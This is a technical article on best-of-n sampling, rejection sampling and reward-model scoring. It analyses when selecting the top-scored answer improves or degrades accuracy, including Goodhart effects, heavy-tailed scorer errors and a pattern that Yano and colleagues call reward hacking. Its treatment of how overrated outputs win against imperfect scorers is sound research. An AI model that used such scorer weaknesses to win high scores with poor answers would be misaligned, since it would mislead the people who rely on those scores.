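| 2 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| 16 | 45% | 68% | 93% |
| 64 | 23% | 68% | 96% |
| Limit | 18% | 68% | 96% |

The curves consist of straight segments. The slope-50 curve bends once, at F = 0.012 and T = 0.61, and the slope-5 curve bends once, at F = 0.15 and T = 0.75. The slope-0.5 curve bends twice, first at F = 0.04 and T = 0.02, then at F = 0.24 and T = 0.87.

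The three scorers perform equally well at n = 2. At n = 4 they differ by a few points, which a small benchmark could easily miss. By n = 64, one is nearly always right and another does worse than picking at random.

### A concave curve rules out a decline

A curve is concave if it never gets steeper from left to right. Since the slope reflects how common correct answers are at each score, concavity means that higher-scored answers are at least as likely to be correct as lower-scored ones. This is the right-or-wrong version of Gui and colleagues' condition that quality never falls as the score rises, which ensures that a larger pool never hurts.

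Dorner and colleagues prove it for right-or-wrong answers by a different route. If a concave curve consists of straight segments, they show that its accuracy has the form

$$A(n) = 1 - (1-p)\sum_i w_i\, x_i^{\,n-1},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1, and no $x_i$ exceeds 1. As n grows, each term shrinks or stays the same, so the error can't increase. Smooth concave curves follow because straight segments can approximate them as closely as needed. For the slope-5 scorer, the formula works out to roughly

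$$A(n) = 0.682 - 0.382 \times 0.67^{\,n-1}.$$

Each extra sample removes a third of the remaining distance to the 68% ceiling. The ceiling comes from a term with $x_i = 1$, which more sampling does not reduce.

So accuracy can fall with n only if the curve is not concave. The slope-0.5 curve, for example, starts shallow, because the highest scores go to 4% of the wrong answers but only 2% of the correct ones, and then becomes much steeper. Its accuracy peaks at 54% with six samples. But accuracy does not always fall when the curve isn't concave. If the curve fails to be concave only among low-scored answers, the effect is almost zero beyond the smallest pools.

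### Why small pools cannot predict large ones

A change confined to the very highest scores barely affects small pools, but it can completely change the limit.

The slope-5 scorer's accuracy is 68% at n = 16 and seems to have settled there. If we changed its scores so that one wrong answer in a thousand outscored every correct answer, accuracy would fall to zero as n grows without bound. If we instead changed them so that a few of the best-scored correct answers outscored every wrong one, accuracy would climb to 100%. Either change would shift accuracy by at most about one percentage point for pools of up to 16.

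Dorner and colleagues prove that this is always possible when a scorer's limit is below 100%. For any pool size and any margin, however small, they construct two other scorers, one with a limit of 0% and the other with a limit of 100%, that match the original within that margin up to that size. Gui and colleagues' warning about extrapolation concerned a later decline to the level of random selection, whereas here the possible outcomes range from 0% to 100%.

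If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, so the accuracy at n = 16 is a guaranteed minimum for larger pools. Concavity gives no useful upper limit, because the altered scorer that reaches 100% can also have a concave curve.

Real scorers may behave more regularly than these constructions. Iyengar tested this on SWE-bench Verified by using pilots of two to six attempts to forecast the accuracy of top-score selection at up to 16 attempts. A simple power law was off by 1.6 percentage points on average, and his own model, which uses the estimated score distributions, was off by 3.3, so short-range forecasts can evidently work. But his model's forecasts depended heavily on what he assumed about the highest scores. With the tail observed in the data, it overestimated accuracy by about 5 points, and with a normal distribution's tail it underestimated accuracy by about 7. Forecasts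 for a pool of hundreds would depend even more on the part of the tail that a small pilot hardly samples.

### Tests with Qwen3 and Llama models

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with two families of open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama, using both as generators and verifiers. A verifier read each answer, reasoned through its steps and scored it from 0 to 10. In most tests the verifier did this five times per answer, and the researchers averaged the scores to make them finer. They checked whether each answer was actually correct by comparing its final answer with the answer key.

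They sampled and scored 1,000 answers to each question. They chose GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, had got wrong on a first attempt, because selection can improve accuracy only a little on questions a model nearly always gets right. From each question's answers, they estimated the ROC curve and predicted the accuracy of best-of-n. They then simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing pools from the same answers.

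The predictions matched the simulations closely, with errors below one percentage point on one question with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. This confirms that the formula works with real, uneven score distributions, including ones with many ties. The curves and the simulated results came from the same answers, so this does not test forecasting.

Dorner and colleagues compared Qwen3 verifiers with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on answers that Qwen3-1.7B generated for GSM8K question 58. Best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for all three up to n = 3 but diverged for larger n. Since accuracy at n = 2 depends only on p and AUROC, the verifiers must have had nearly the same AUROC on this question. Their ROC curves were similar near the upper-right corner but had different slopes near the origin, as the theory requires.

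The theory covers one prompt at a time, so the researchers also tested the verifiers on whole benchmarks, the GSM8K test set and MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. On GSM8K, the 4-billion and 32-billion verifiers again performed equally well with few samples, but the larger one did noticeably better with more. A developer who had tested only with few samples might have missed this difference and chosen the smaller verifier to save money.

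### Rejection sampling at equal compute

Best-of-n always draws n answers, even if the first one is excellent. Rejection sampling, in Dorner and colleagues' sense, stops at the first answer whose score passes a threshold. Its accuracy is the share of correct answers among all those that pass,

$$\frac{p\,T(F)}{p\,T(F) + (1-p)F},$$

and the average number of draws is 1 divided by the probability that an answer passes.

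With a perfect scorer and p = 0.3, rejection sampling always ends with a correct answer and needs 3.3 draws on average. Best-of-n with four draws still fails 24% of the time, because some pools contain no correct answer. Rejection sampling does better with fewer draws on average because it keeps drawing until it finds a correct answer, then stops.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n with the same average number of draws. With the slope-5 scorer and two draws on average, rejection sampling reaches 49% accuracy, against 43% for best-of-2. With three, it reaches the ceiling of 68%, while best-of-3 reaches 51%. Best-of-n needs about ten draws to come within a percentage point of that ceiling. With unlimited draws, the two methods are equally accurate because both return answers from the very top of the score range.

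The benchmark runs showed the same pattern. On both GSM8K and MATH500, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for a given average number of samples, but the advantage disappeared as that number grew. The researchers stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted the question as wrong if no answer had passed, so the comparison, if anything, understates its accuracy. On the question with Llama-3.2-3B, rejection sampling was also more accurate with a verifier whose ROC curve was not entirely concave.

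However, concavity does matter when the top scores are bad. With the slope-0.5 scorer, rejection sampling that averages 16 draws is right 39% of the time, compared with 45% for best-of-16, because its strict threshold accepts mainly overrated answers. A looser threshold that accepts 43% of all answers would be right 61% of the time and average only 2.3 draws. That is better than best-of-n at any pool size, because the returned answer comes from a broad group of well-scored answers instead of the few at the top.

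Finding such a threshold is the main practical difficulty, because the right value depends on how the scores for that prompt are distributed, which nobody knows in advance. The number of draws also varies, and drawing answers one after another takes longer than drawing them in parallel. When the number of attempts is fixed, best-of-n can be the better choice. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar compared it with picking at random among the attempts whose scores passed a threshold. With at least two attempts, choosing the top score beat every threshold he tried. With a single attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct solutions when there was no other attempt to replace them.

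Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, raise a different objection. They limit how far the returned answers may depart from the model's own distribution, and a rule that accepts one answer in ten may exceed that limit because it makes each accepted answer ten times as likely as before. To stay within the limit, they propose a version that sometimes accepts an answer the verifier has rejected. In their analysis and experiments, rejection methods of this kind suit tight limits, and best-of-n is preferable when the limit is loose.

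The limit shared by these two methods may also apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues consider training that rewards a model for answers that score above a threshold and penalizes it for departing from its original behavior. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling with that threshold. Its accuracy would then also be limited by how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

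## Ordinary scoring noise and the growing gap between score and quality

Even a scorer with no systematic bias will rate some answers a little too high and others a little too low. These errors may cancel out over all answers, but not among winners, because an overrated answer is more likely to come first than an equally good underrated one. The winner's score is therefore usually too high, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates, but if the noise follows a bell curve, the winner's true quality keeps rising too.

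### A high score is partly luck

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the effect with a very simple model. An answer's score S is its true quality X plus noise Z:

$$S = X + Z.$$

In this model, quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. The noise can be the same every time a candidate is scored. For example, a scorer might always add points for a certain phrase, and the model still applies if that phrase is unrelated to quality.

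Suppose the true quality of a model's answers averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring noise averages zero with a standard deviation of 10.2. An answer that scores 90 may be worth 90, or it may be worth 75 and have gained 15 points from noise. The model produces answers near 75 about 29 times as often as answers near 90, so noise very likely raised this answer's score.

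The expected quality at a given score follows in three steps:

1. Because the noise is independent of quality, the covariance of X and S is just Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z).
2. Let b = Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Then X − bS has zero covariance with S. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence.
3. The average of X − bS is therefore the same at every score. Moving bS to the other side gives the expected quality at score c.

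When the noise averages zero, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\bigl(c - \mathbb{E}[X]\bigr).$$

In the example the fraction is 100/(100 + 104), or 0.49. An answer that scores 30 points above average has an expected quality only 14.7 points above average, so the answer with a score of 90 has an expected quality of 74.7. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction as describing how selection pressure divides between quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. They also show that the identity holds approximately when quality is normally distributed and the noise is not, provided the noise stays within narrow limits.

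### What this does to best-of-n

Let r be the correlation between score and quality. In this model r² equals the shrinkage fraction, so a fraction of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7. Let $M_n$ be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives values of 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100. For n = 1,000, $M_n$ is 3.24.

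The winner has the highest of n normally distributed scores. Measured in standard deviations of quality, scores have a standard deviation of 1/r, so the winner's score is on average $M_n/r$ above the mean. The losing candidates' scores carry no further information about the winner's quality, so the shrinkage identity applies to the winner as it does to any other answer. Multiplying by r² gives the winner's expected gain in true quality:

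$$r^2 \times \frac{M_n}{r} = r\,M_n.$$

Statisticians have long known this formula. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) uses it to speed up database searches and credits it to David and Galambos.

With r = 0.7, the averages are as follows, in standard deviations of quality above a single random answer. Small mismatches come from rounding.

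| n | Gain the score suggests | True gain | Gap between the two | Gain of a perfect scorer | Shortfall from perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 2.52 | 1.24 | 1.29 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 3.58 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 2.27 | 2.36 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

On the 60-point scale, the highest-scoring answer in a pool of 100 has an average score of 95.8 but an average true quality of 77.6. The best answer in the pool has an average true quality of 85.1.

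The gap is the difference between the selected candidate's score and its actual quality, and the shortfall is the quality the user loses because the scorer is imperfect. A developer who watches only the scores will overestimate the benefit of reranking by a factor of two at every n in the table. The user still gets 70% of the benefit a perfect scorer would deliver, because recovery in this model is $rM_n/M_n = r$ for any pool size.

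These are averages, and individual pools vary a good deal. However large the pool, the variance of the winner's true quality never falls below (1 − r²) times the variance of quality among all answers. With r = 0.7, the winner is worse than an average answer in about 20% of pools of four and about 1% of pools of 100.

All the columns grow in proportion to $M_n$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that $M_n$ is at most $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ and approaches it as n grows. The gain and the gap between score and quality therefore both grow very slowly. Ten billion draws give an expected maximum of 6.45, so doubling the gain from a pool of 1,000 would take more than ten billion samples.

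A related limit on the gap holds even if quality isn't normally distributed. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) concerns a system that repeatedly tries changes to the software around a language model and keeps the version that scores highest on 48 tasks. If the noise in each score is no more spread out than a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the winner among K versions scores at most $s\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ above its true value on average. Single-run scores had a standard deviation of 0.023, so the best of four would be at most 0.038 too high on average. Averaging four runs of each version would halve that limit.

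### Pairwise accuracy is enough in this model

With normal noise, the scorer puts the better of two answers first with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.7 therefore means a pairwise accuracy of about 75%. Conversely, 85% accuracy implies a correlation of 0.89, and 95% implies 0.99. Since recovery equals r, pairwise accuracy alone determines how well best-of-n does at every pool size. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to link a reward model's accuracy to the quality lost in selection.

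Independent normal noise affects good and bad answers alike, whereas the errors of scorers A and B were in particular parts of the ranking, which made their pairwise accuracy misleading. A developer could reasonably choose a scorer by ordinary pairwise accuracy if they had good reason to believe its errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, but they can't tell this from the accuracy figure itself.

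### The best candidate usually loses

The normal model shows how far top-1 accuracy can fall while the returned answers get better. With r = 0.7:

| n | Top-1 accuracy (approximate) | Top-1 accuracy of a random pick | Share of the model's answers that an answer of the winner's average quality beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 25% | 76% |
| 16 | 37% | 6% | 89% |
| 100 | 22% | 1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.1% | 99% |

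The same pattern holds for a weaker scorer. In simulations with a correlation of 0.25, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* found that top-1 accuracy fell from 58% at n = 2 to 11% at n = 20, while the selected candidate's expected quality rose from 0.14 to 0.47 standard deviations above average.

For any correlation below one between score and quality, top-1 accuracy falls toward zero as n grows. This follows from a result in Sibuya (1960), *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, which Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014) explain in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*. If score and quality are normal variables with correlation below one, the share of answers in the top fraction by score that are also in the same top fraction by quality goes to zero as that fraction shrinks.

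Sibuya's result also limits top-1 accuracy. On average, a pool of n candidates contains about five from the top 5/n of the model's answers by score and about five from the top 5/n by quality. The highest-scored candidate falls outside the top group by score less than 1% of the time, and the best candidate falls outside the top group by quality equally rarely. Otherwise, the scorer can pick the best candidate only if some candidate belongs to both groups. The expected number of such candidates is five times the share in Sibuya's result, so it goes to zero as n grows. Top-1 accuracy therefore falls below 2% for large enough n, and replacing five with a larger number lowers that bound as far as desired.

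The decline can be slow. A measure of joint extremes that Kiriliouk and colleagues describe implies that top-1 accuracy eventually shrinks roughly like

$$n^{-(1-r)/(1+r)}.$$

At r = 0.7, making the pool ten times larger reduces the scorer's chance of picking the best candidate by about a third. At r = 0.95, it reduces that chance by only about 6%. The true decline is somewhat steeper because the formula omits a factor that changes more slowly. In both cases, top-1 accuracy falls much more slowly than the 1/n accuracy of random selection. In the table, the scorer is about twice as likely as a random pick to find the best of four candidates and over 100 times as likely to find the best of 1,000.

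As the pool grows, the scorer must improve to keep top-1 accuracy constant. For an even chance of picking the best candidate, the correlation between score and quality has to be about 0.58 at n = 4, 0.70 at n = 6, 0.83 at n = 16 and 0.91 at n = 100. Few scorers of open-ended answers are likely to reach 0.91, because even careful human labelers often disagree.

Best-of-n usually misses the best candidate in a large pool, but as with near-ties, a very good one is enough. A test that reports only top-1 accuracy would show this scorer getting steadily worse from n = 4 to n = 1,000, even though its users got steadily better answers. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* criticizes all-or-nothing criteria in general for the same reason, since selection will miss the best candidate even with a correlation of 0.9999 if the pool is large enough.

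Missing the best candidate still lowers the quality of the selected answer, and the shortfall grows in absolute terms, tripling from 0.31 to 0.97 standard deviations in the earlier table. If an answer is useful only when it is exceptional, as with a proof that must be complete, the right measure is the chance that the selected answer meets that standard, rather than average quality on a normal scale.

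### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts encountered the same problem when comparing investments and projects, and Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen alternative tends to turn out worse than estimated, because picking the highest estimate favors alternatives whose value was overestimated.

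They worked through a case with three alternatives whose estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The true values are equally spaced, and the spacing varies. Their first figures for the disappointment were too low because of an error in a simulation, and Smith and Winkler published these corrected ones in 2007:

| Spacing between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
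|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest in the first row, where all three alternatives are equally good and choosing any of them does no harm. A large gap between score and quality can therefore arise just because the candidates were close in quality and noise determined which one scored highest, so it isn't evidence that selection went wrong.

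The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average before using it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both did this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates from the data how much to shrink. For the scorer with r = 0.7, multiplying each score's distance from the average by 0.49 makes the winner's corrected score right on average.

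Shrinking every score by the same fraction corrects the forecast but leaves the order unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same answer as before. The order can change only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one candidate scores 2.0 standard deviations above average on a single reading, and another averages 1.5 over four readings with independent noise. Averaging four readings leaves a quarter of the noise variance, so shrinkage cuts the second score only to 1.19 but the first to 0.98, and the second candidate has the higher expected quality.

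### Why this noise cannot make quality fall

In the normal model, expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. The curve Q(u) therefore never falls, so a larger pool never lowers the average quality of the selected candidate.

The conclusion doesn't depend on quality being normal. Gui and colleagues prove it for any distribution of quality within fixed limits, as long as the noise is normal and independent of quality. If G(s) is the expected quality of answers with score s, then

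$$G'(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X \mid S = s)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

At any given score, the slope of expected quality is the variance of true quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the noise. Variances can't be negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises. As the pool grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the highest quality the model can produce. Gui and colleagues found no decline with normal noise in simulations with evenly spread quality, six correlations and pools of up to 512.

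For right-or-wrong answers, best-of-n accuracy at large n depends on how steep the ROC curve is at the origin. If correct and wrong answers have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but correct answers score higher on average, the ratio of correct to wrong answers grows without limit as the score rises. The curve is then infinitely steep at the origin, and accuracy tends to 100% as n grows, even for a scorer with a modest AUROC.

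Gui and colleagues advise pursuing these slow gains only when sampling takes little computation. But with this kind of noise, a pool that is too large wastes computation but doesn't make the answers worse.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues also inferred from the shrinkage identity that true quality would always rise with the score if regressional Goodhart were the only effect. But in their experiments quality first rose and then fell, so either the noise did not fit the model's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present. They expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible.

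## Rare overrated candidates and how they come to win large pools

A scorer may occasionally give a bad answer a very high score, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such an answer. Unlike normal noise that is unrelated to quality, these rare large errors can make the selected answer worse as the pool grows.

### One wrong answer in a hundred

Suppose a model answers a math question correctly 30% of the time. The scorer ranks correct answers above 99% of the wrong ones, but it ranks the other 1% of wrong answers above everything else. These overrated answers make up 0.7% of the model's output. The scorer's AUROC is 0.99, because a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 99% of the time.

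Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the pool has no overrated answer and at least one correct answer. Each draw avoids the overrated answers with probability 0.993, so the whole pool avoids them with probability $0.993^n$. But some of those pools contain nothing except ordinary wrong answers. An ordinary wrong answer has probability 0.693, so this happens with probability $0.693^n$. Subtracting it leaves

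$$A(n) = 0.993^n - 0.693^n.$$

| n | Pool has no correct answer | Pool has an overrated answer | Accuracy of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 24% | 3% | 74% |
| 11 | 2% | 7% | 91% |
| 64 | practically never | 36% | 64% |
| 256 | practically never | 83% | 17% |

In small pools, the main risk is that the model never produces a correct answer. That risk shrinks by about 30% with every draw and is almost gone by n = 11. The risk of drawing an overrated answer keeps growing slowly as the pool grows. With ten candidates in the pool, an eleventh turns a failure into a success 0.8% of the time and a success into a failure 0.6% of the time. A twelfth helps 0.5% of the time and hurts 0.6% of the time, so accuracy peaks at 11. From n = 172 on, picking an answer at random would be more accurate than picking the top-ranked one.

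Making the error rarer delays the collapse much more than it moves the peak. If the scorer overrates one wrong answer in 1,000, accuracy peaks at n = 17 instead of 11 and reaches almost 99%. It is still 84% at n = 256, and it drops below random selection only after about 1,700 samples, ten times as many as before.

With the same AUROC but normally distributed scores of equal spread for correct and wrong answers, best-of-64 would be right nearly every time.

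### Extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes two forms of extremal Goodhart, in which the usual relation between a measure and the goal can fail at extreme values.

One is model insufficiency, where the measure is an approximation that was accurate enough in the range where people had checked it. For example, someone may fit a simple curve to data because the more complicated terms are tiny in the observed range. Selecting for extreme values then picks points where those terms are large.

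The other is a change in regime, where the relation changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. The relation between readings and damage in ordinary weather then no longer holds in a storm, even if someone has measured it perfectly.

In best-of-n, harmful extremal Goodhart appears as a downturn in Q(u), the average true quality of answers at score quantile u. For the scorer with the 1% error, Q is 0 up to quantile 0.693, 1 from there to quantile 0.993, and 0 above that. A higher score is therefore a good sign except in the top 0.7% of the range, where average quality drops from 1 to 0.

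Reward models may be vulnerable to both problems. They are trained on comparisons of mostly ordinary answers, while the winner of a pool of 256 is on average at the 0.996 quantile of the reward model's scores. Their training data may include very few answers that they would score that highly.

### What an extreme score implies about quality

Errors independent of quality can also cause a downturn if very large ones are common enough. Gui and colleagues analyze scores that equal true quality plus such an error, where quality has a fixed minimum and maximum. They find that the result in very large pools depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

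Take right-or-wrong answers, with quality 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose an answer scores 10. Either it is correct and the error was 9, or it is wrong and the error was 10. How much the score favors the first explanation depends on how much more common an error of 9 is than an error of 10. In general, if f is the density of the error and p the base accuracy, then

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{f(s-1)}{f(s)}.$$

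For three kinds of error, the last ratio behaves very differently as the score s rises:

- With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the ratio is $e^{s - 1/2}$, which grows without limit. An error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that the answer is almost certainly correct.
- Laplace errors follow an exponential curve on each side of zero, so each additional point makes an error rarer by the same factor. With a scale of 1, the ratio is about 2.7 at every score above 1.
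- Errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so the ratio approaches 1 and the score ends up carrying no information.

With a base accuracy of 30%, the probability that an answer is correct is then:

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
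| 3 | 84% | 54% | 56% |
| 6 | 99% | 54% | 45% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 54% | 39% |
| 30 | practically 100% | 54% | 33% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 54% | 31% |

As n grows, the average quality of the answer best-of-n selects approaches the average quality of the highest-scoring candidates. With normal errors, it keeps rising toward the best the model can produce. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the model's average and its best. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of random selection. In that case, if any pool size does better than random, there is a best pool size, and going beyond it makes the answers worse.

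Gui and colleagues also identify the exact condition under which expected quality never falls as the score rises, however quality is distributed. The logarithm of the error's density must be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. For any error that does not, there is a case with just two levels of quality in which expected quality falls over part of the score range.

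In the simulations in which normal errors caused no decline, Laplace errors caused no clear decline either. Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom caused a clear decline at all six correlations between score and quality. Higher correlations delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A t distribution with that many degrees of freedom is almost normal, and quality returns to average extremely slowly. The remaining advantage over random selection shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/\nu}$, where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At n = 512, that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 and 0.81 for ν = 30.

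The best pool size can be small. For right-or-wrong answers with a base accuracy of 50%, Gui and colleagues calculate that accuracy peaks at n = 5 with one degree of freedom, n = 11 with three, and n = 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors lowered the peak accuracy but barely changed the pool size at which it occurred.

Even occasional heavy-tailed errors can cause this. Gui and colleagues consider errors that are normal except for a small, random share that are heavy-tailed. However small that share, average quality returns to that of random selection as the pool grows, because nearly all the extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors. Halving the share doubles the pool size at which a given loss of quality becomes possible.

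### Errors that favor weak answers

Independent heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of selection, but in very large pools they don't make it worse than random. In the 1% example, by contrast, accuracy falls toward zero. The difference is that the 1% errors affect only wrong answers. If the scorer instead gave a huge random boost to 1% of all answers, correct and wrong alike, 30% of the boosted answers would be correct. The two cases look the same in small pools:

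| n | Scorer overrates 1% of wrong answers | Scorer boosts 1% of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 74% |
| 11 | 91% | 91% |
| 64 | 64% | 67% |
| 256 | 17% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30% |

Errors can favor weak answers even when they average zero for every answer, if they vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed, that correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1.0, and that wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.3.

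A correct answer needs an error of two standard deviations to reach a score of 3, and a wrong one needs 2.3, so a score of 3 suggests that the answer is correct. But to reach a score of 6, a correct answer needs an error of five standard deviations, while a wrong one needs only 4.6. At high enough scores, the wrong answers' larger spread matters more than their lower average.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. For an answer of quality r whose errors have standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of the probability density at score s is

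$$-\frac{s^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} + \frac{s\,r}{\sigma(r)^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma(r)^2} - \log \sigma(r) + \text{constant}.$$

When $s$ is very large, the $s^2$ term outweighs the rest, and it depends on quality only through the spread. Quality itself first appears in the smaller $s$ term. If one level of quality has a larger spread than all others, the winner's quality approaches that level as $n$ grows. This helps the user if that level is the best, but if it is the worst, best-of-n ends up choosing the worst answers.

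In all six simulated settings where the scorer made larger errors on good answers, the quality of the selected answers was still highest at n = 512. In four of the six settings where it made larger errors on weak answers, quality clearly declined. The biggest drop was 1.9 standard deviations, which left the selected answers worse than random ones. In one of these four settings, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

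### Means decide small pools and spreads decide large ones

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-n on right-or-wrong questions as a comparison between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest score among the wrong ones. The returned answer is correct if the first is higher. If each answer has probability p of being correct, a pool of n answers contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) wrong ones.

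In a pool of two, accuracy improves on a single sample if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. With normal scores, this means that correct answers have the higher mean. In a very large pool, the winner comes from the far upper tail, and the group with the larger standard deviation supplies it. Together, these two comparisons give four patterns:

| Higher mean score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
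|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises toward 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls toward 0% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises toward 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0% |

If the spreads are exactly equal, the group with the higher mean wins in the limit.

Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. To estimate when the wrong answers catch up, they use the standard approximation that the largest of m normal draws is about $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. For large n, they ignore the difference between log n, log np and log n(1 − p). With the subscripts c and w for correct and wrong, the two maxima are then equal when

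$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Collecting the square roots on one side gives

$$\sqrt{2\log n} = g, \quad \text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c},$$

and squaring and solving for n gives the crossover

$$n^* = e^{g^2/2}.$$

For a mean gap of 1 and spreads of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover is at about 260 candidates. The exponential makes the crossover very sensitive to the difference in spreads. If wrong answers had a spread of 1.2, it would be at about 270,000 candidates, and with 1.5 it would be at only 7.

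The crossover is not the best pool size, as Yano and colleagues point out. With spreads of 1.0 and 1.3 and a base accuracy of 30%, a direct calculation from the two distributions gives these approximate accuracies:

| n | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 64 | 49% |
| 256 | 44% |
| 1,024 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 24% |

Accuracy peaks at around n = 20, far below the crossover of 260. The share of correct answers is highest at a score of about 2.45, and only 4% of the model's answers score above that. Once most winners come from that top 4%, more samples lower accuracy. The decline is slow, though, and accuracy stays above that of a random pick until n is between 3,000 and 4,000. In Yano and colleagues' simulations, the crossover matched the best pool size well, so how well it estimates that size evidently depends on the parameters.

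Even when the correct answers win in the limit, an imperfect scorer slows progress. With a perfect scorer, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n. With normal scores and a larger spread for correct answers, it shrinks roughly like

$$n^{-\left((\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2 - 1\right)},$$

apart from factors that change more slowly. If the spread of correct answers is 1.3 times that of wrong ones, this term falls by a factor of about five when the pool becomes ten times larger.

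The same contest arises when scores are not normally distributed. Yano and colleagues stress that a heavy tail in the overall scores is no problem if it comes from correct answers. According to Gui and colleagues, when answers are either right or wrong, the group whose scores have the heavier tail wins as n goes to infinity. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread wins, and the difference in means matters only if the spreads are also equal.

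### Scores from six reward models

Yano and colleagues tested which pattern real scorers follow, using an existing dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem. The dataset covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that answered it, in mathematics, formal proof and programming. They scored the answers with six highly ranked open reward models and simulated best-of-n by drawing pools of answers from the dataset.

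The paper compares the scores of correct and wrong answers for the six reward models on three sets of math answers, or 18 combinations in all. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, 71% of cases had both a higher mean for correct answers and a larger spread for wrong ones, a pattern that should eventually cause accuracy to decline as the pool grows.

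Yet overall accuracy did not decline, and it was still rising at n = 8,192 for each of the four reward models with fully tabulated results. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for example, it rose from 33% at n = 32 to 39% at n = 8,192.

There are at least two possible reasons. One is that in many cases the crossover may lie far beyond 8,192 candidates. One reward model's published average variances were 2.3 for correct answers and 2.5 for wrong ones, so close that the formula puts the crossover beyond any feasible pool size.

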